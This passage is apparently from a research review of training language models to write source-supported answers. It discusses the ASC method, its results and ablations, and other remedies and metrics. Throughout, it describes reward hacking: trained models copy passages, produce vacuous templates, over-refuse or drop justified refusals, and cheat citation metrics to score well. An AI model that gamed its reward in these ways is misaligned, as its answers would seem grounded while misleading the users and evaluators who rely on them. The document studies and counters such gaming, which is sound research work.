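A sentence that fails any of the three tests gets the lowest advantage in its group (Proposition 1 in the paper). This is because it gets zero credit, the lowest possible, and subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the order. The advantage is negative as long as some sentence in the group earns credit. If none does, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

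The guarantee is only as good as the tests. If the checker wrongly accepts an invented detail, ASC rewards the sentence that contains it.

None of the tests measures relevance either, so a supported but off-topic sentence in the model's own words still earns credit. A relevance term like the one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* could address this.

The graded credit may even strengthen the incentive to be vague. If the checker gives a specific claim a probability of 0.7 and a weaker version 0.95, the credit rises from 0.49 to 0.93, whereas a pass-or-fail score would give both the same credit. The vacuity test catches only claims so weak that the question already supports them, and CORE has a similar limitation.

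### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained four models on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested the models on other questions from those two sets and on three sets not used in training: ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists. The main measure was the authored error rate, the share of authored sentences that the passages do not support. The judge was Gemma-4-31B, a language model from a different family than the training checker.

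The table gives averages over the five sets, before and after training with ASC. Supported sentences are authored ones that a held-out checker accepts.

| Model | Authored error rate | Supported sentences per answer | Copy share | Words | Vacuous share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% | 97 → 109 | 28% → 13% | 4.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% | 104 → 111 | 26% → 13% | 5.3% → 1.0% |
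| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% | 50 → 55 | 24% → 14% | 4.7% → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% | 53 → 56 | 20% → 14% | 4.3% → 2.5% |

Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the error rate fell by a median of 38%, and supported authored sentences increased by a median of 46%. The error rate fell in all 20, but the change was statistically significant in only 14.

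The 46% figure comes from MiniCheck-Flan-T5, which is closely related to the training checker, so it is not very independent evidence. Gemma's judgments are better evidence that content increased, since they also show more supported authored sentences per answer in every setting.

Pham and colleagues count a policy as taking a shortcut if its copy share, vacuous share or refusal rate rises by more than three points, or if its answers fall below 85% of their original length. By this definition, ASC never took a shortcut, while the three comparison methods (GRPO with a KL penalty, the copy penalty, and a plain reward for each supported sentence) took one in 55 of 60 results.

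That rule affects the ranking. The plain sentence reward had a slightly lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models, but it copied more than the untrained model in every setting, typically by about four points. With a ten-point margin instead of three, ASC has the lowest error rate among the methods without a shortcut in only 8 of the 20 settings. ASC's lead in supported authored sentences doesn't depend on the margin. It averaged 0.5 to 0.9 more per answer than the sentence reward.

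For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two human annotators judged one random authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one from after, without knowing which model had written each. They found 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a difference that chance would produce about 1% of the time. This is a relative reduction of 25%, compared with the 38% Gemma had measured for the same model and questions. The improvement is real, but the headline figure may be somewhat too high.

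**Whole answers.** Two language-model judges rated ASC's answers about equal to the untrained model's, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Human annotators preferred ASC in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model in 12, with the rest tied. A split that uneven would occur by chance roughly one time in eight. These results support the claim that quality didn't fall, but not that it rose. ASC's answers also covered slightly more of the key points in reference answers (46.8%, up from 45.0%), so there is no sign that vagueness made the answers much less informative.

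### Removing one part at a time

The next table shows the results when Pham and colleagues changed parts of ASC on Qwen3.5-9B, again averaged over the five question sets.

| Version | Authored error rate | Supported sentences | Copy share | Vacuous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 28% |
| Full ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 13% |
| No copy test | 2.5% | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| No vacuity test | 4.0% | 2.9 | 21% | 19% |
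| Pass-or-fail credit | 3.5% | 3.0 | 21% | 13% |
| One advantage per answer | 4.0% | 3.3 | 25% | 18% |
| Plain sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 26% |

The version without the copy test had the lowest error rate, but it copied more than the model had before training and wrote fewer supported sentences of its own. Anyone looking only at the error rate would have chosen it.

Removing the vacuity test had its clearest effect on ExpertQA, where the error rate doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%. The evidence for graded credit is weaker, because graded credit beat pass-or-fail credit by 0.6 points, while two runs of full ASC with different random seeds differed by 0.4 points.

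### Limits

The copy test compares strings, so a policy could in principle learn to pass it by changing every fifth word. Pham and colleagues looked for this and didn't find it. ASC produced fewer near-copies than the untrained model in 17 of 20 settings, and its copied share stayed below the untrained model's when they lowered the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4. Longer training or a stronger model might still produce this behavior. The largest model they trained had 9 billion parameters, and each comparison method had only one run per model.

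A more immediate problem is that ASC discourages refusals even when the passages don't contain the answer. The untrained models refused 575 questions, and Gemma rated 85% of those refusals correct. After training with ASC, the models answered most of the questions they had correctly refused. Gemma rated the new answer better in only 32% of 181 such comparisons. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate objective for justified refusals.

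### Other remedies

ASC targets copying and empty sentences. Other remedies address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it discourages | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring metrics to agree | Errors peculiar to one checker | Copying and dropped detail |
| Adding a correctness reward | Empty, off-topic and refused answers | Copying, and questions with no known answer |
| Scoring each sentence and citation | Bad citations, and cutting sentences to protect an average | Copying |
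| Retraining the checker | Checker errors found so far | Shortcuts that the checker correctly accepts |
| Stopping early | Shortcuts that appear late | Shortcuts that appear early |

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* builds preference pairs from two similar summaries of the same text, and trains on a pair only if two metrics prefer the same summary. One metric measures similarity of meaning to the source, and the other is the NLI method SummaC. Requiring agreement excluded 27% to 37% of the pairs.

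For BART on XSum, training on SummaC's preferences alone gave an AlignScore of 79.7. Using both metrics without the agreement rule gave 78.5, and adding the rule gave 86.6. But the rule lowered the score in 5 of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and pairing method, including all four that trained BART or GPT-J on Reddit posts.

Agreement between metrics removes errors only if the metrics make different ones. Both of these metrics favour text that stays close to the source, so neither would penalise copying. ChatGPT's preference for the ordinary models' more detailed summaries suggests that dropping detail remained a problem too. Agreement among reward models may not help either. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained several on different parts of the data to see whether together they would expose reward hacking, but all their scores kept rising as training continued.

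Rewarding correctness and support together can prevent each reward from undermining the other. In *GRACE*, rewarding only the final answer improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Scores from a judge in another model family showed a similar drop, from 68.2 to 64.8. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both answers and reasoning. *MedAgent-R1* reports a similar failure in search agents, which can retrieve evidence, ignore it and guess from memory if only the final answer is rewarded.

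**Sentence-level citation rewards.** Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained Llama-2-7B with three rewards. The model gained 0.2 for each expected fact it included, each sentence its cited passages supported, and each useful citation. It lost 0.2 for each expected fact it left out, each unsupported sentence, and each useless citation. Attaching these rewards to the relevant sentence or citation worked better than giving the whole answer their total. On ASQA, 77.8% of sentences were supported, compared with 74.9%, and the model gave 40.1% of the expected answers, compared with 37.3%.

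The correctness reward mattered most for questions whose answers are lists. Without it, the model found 12.6% of the correct items, down from 17.5%. Without the two citation rewards, support on ASQA fell from 77.7% to 49.5% as the model wrote longer answers to include more of the expected facts.

This scheme still rewarded copying. A copied sentence with the right citation adds 0.4 to the reward. Supplying a missing fact adds the same amount, because it replaces a loss of 0.2 with a gain of 0.2. Huang and colleagues noticed that answers became more extractive after training. Even so, 12 of the 19 citation errors they found in a sample of 30 answers were misreadings of the passages. The same NLI model supplied the reward and the main evaluation scores, so the measured gains in support may be too large.

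**Retraining the checker.** A developer can collect the policy's latest outputs, have people label them, and retrain the checker before the next round of training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this approach with models of human preference rather than entailment checkers. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label the outputs.

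Over-optimization decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and most of the benefit came in the first three rounds. Training each new reward model on the data from all previous rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was reliable, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

This should help when a source checker overrates invented details or certain phrases. It can't help with copying, because people would correctly label a copied sentence as supported and the retrained checker would still accept it.

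**Early stopping** works only if the policy improves before it starts to exploit the reward, and if the developer has another measure that shows when the exploitation starts. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, the learned reward kept rising on validation data after the agent's success rate had peaked and begun to fall. But in Pham and colleagues' run with plain GRPO, answers had already shrunk within the first quarter of training. With a KL penalty, refusals by the Qwen models were already rising at the first checkpoint. Stopping sooner would have limited the damage, but the model may never have become better grounded without also taking a shortcut.

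### Testing a claimed gain

A score used to guide training or selection is no longer a fair measure of the result. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), a study of machine translation, calls this metric interference and warns that switching to another metric may not be enough. If the two metrics have similar errors, optimizing for one inflates both. Language-model judges also tend to favour text from models in their own family. The held-out checker should therefore come from a different family than both the training checker and the policy, and it still needs to be used alongside other measures.

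| Measure | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out checker | Errors peculiar to the training checker | Omission and shared blind spots |
| Human labels | Errors that both checkers accept | Useful sentences the model no longer writes |
| Copy share | Verbatim copying | Close paraphrase |
| Length | Shrinking answers | Padding |
| Vacuous share | Sentences that say no more than the question | Claims that are only slightly weaker |
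| Refusal rate | Declining to answer | Changing the subject |
| Whole-answer preference | Irrelevance and missing detail | Subtle factual errors |

Any one of these measures can look fine while another reveals a problem. When Pham and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with plain GRPO, its copy share on ASQA fell from 45.5% to 4.6% and its refusals fell from 7% to zero. But its answers also shrank from 24 words to 8, and its vacuous share rose from 26% to 59%, because it had learned a near-empty template. Qwen3.5-9B failed in the opposite way under the same reward, with its copy share almost doubling while its vacuous share fell slightly.

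Counting the supported sentences per answer that the model wrote itself is also useful, because the count falls when the model copies more or writes less. For summaries, effective faithfulness, which compares a model with control models that copy as much as it does, serves a similar purpose.

Human labels are expensive, but they can show whether the automatic judge is still reliable after training. Gemma's labels matched the annotators' on 85.5% of sentences from the untrained models and 90.8% of those from models trained with ASC, so training with ASC had not made Gemma's labels less accurate. Annotators should judge outputs from before and after training under the same instructions, without knowing which model produced them.

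A single refusal rate does not separate justified refusals from unjustified ones, so refusals need to be broken down by whether the passages contain an answer. With the copy penalty, 47% of the models' 3,821 refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

Whole-answer comparisons depend on the judge's biases. Pham and colleagues tested three sets of instructions before showing the judge any trained model's answers. They checked whether it preferred copied wording to a paraphrase, rewarded padding, and detected a planted error. With the instructions they chose, Gemma picked the copied version 47% of the time, the padded answer 16%, and the answer without the planted error 99%. The second judge, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, picked the copied version 63% of the time, so its verdicts probably understate the quality of answers that copy less.

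The metrics also need testing, and an easy way is to score a system built to cheat. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* did this for ALCE, its benchmark for cited answers. One fake system returned the top search result and cited it. Another returned only the first two sentences of that result. The table compares them with ChatGPT on ASQA. MAUVE, the fluency score, measures how closely a set of texts resembles human-written answers.

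| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Fluency | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.6% | 66.6 | 40.4% |
| Whole top passage | 99.4% | 20.8 | 35.1% |
| First two sentences | 98.7% | 67.2 | 18.9% |

Citation scores alone would have ranked both fakes far above ChatGPT. The correctness score exposed the second fake. The fluency score exposed the first, but mostly because a 100-word passage is much longer than a typical human answer, and the paper warns that this score is sensitive to length and style. The correctness score would have done little to expose the first fake, because the full passage contained almost as many expected answers as ChatGPT's response. A policy that copied two well-chosen sentences could pass all three tests, so ALCE's metrics still need to be paired with a measure of copy share.

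The choice of correctness measure also matters. On ELI5, copying the top passage scored 19.1 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human answer, and ChatGPT scored 20.6. When the benchmark instead measured what share of the human answer's key claims each response contained, the copied passage scored 3.0% and ChatGPT 12.0%.
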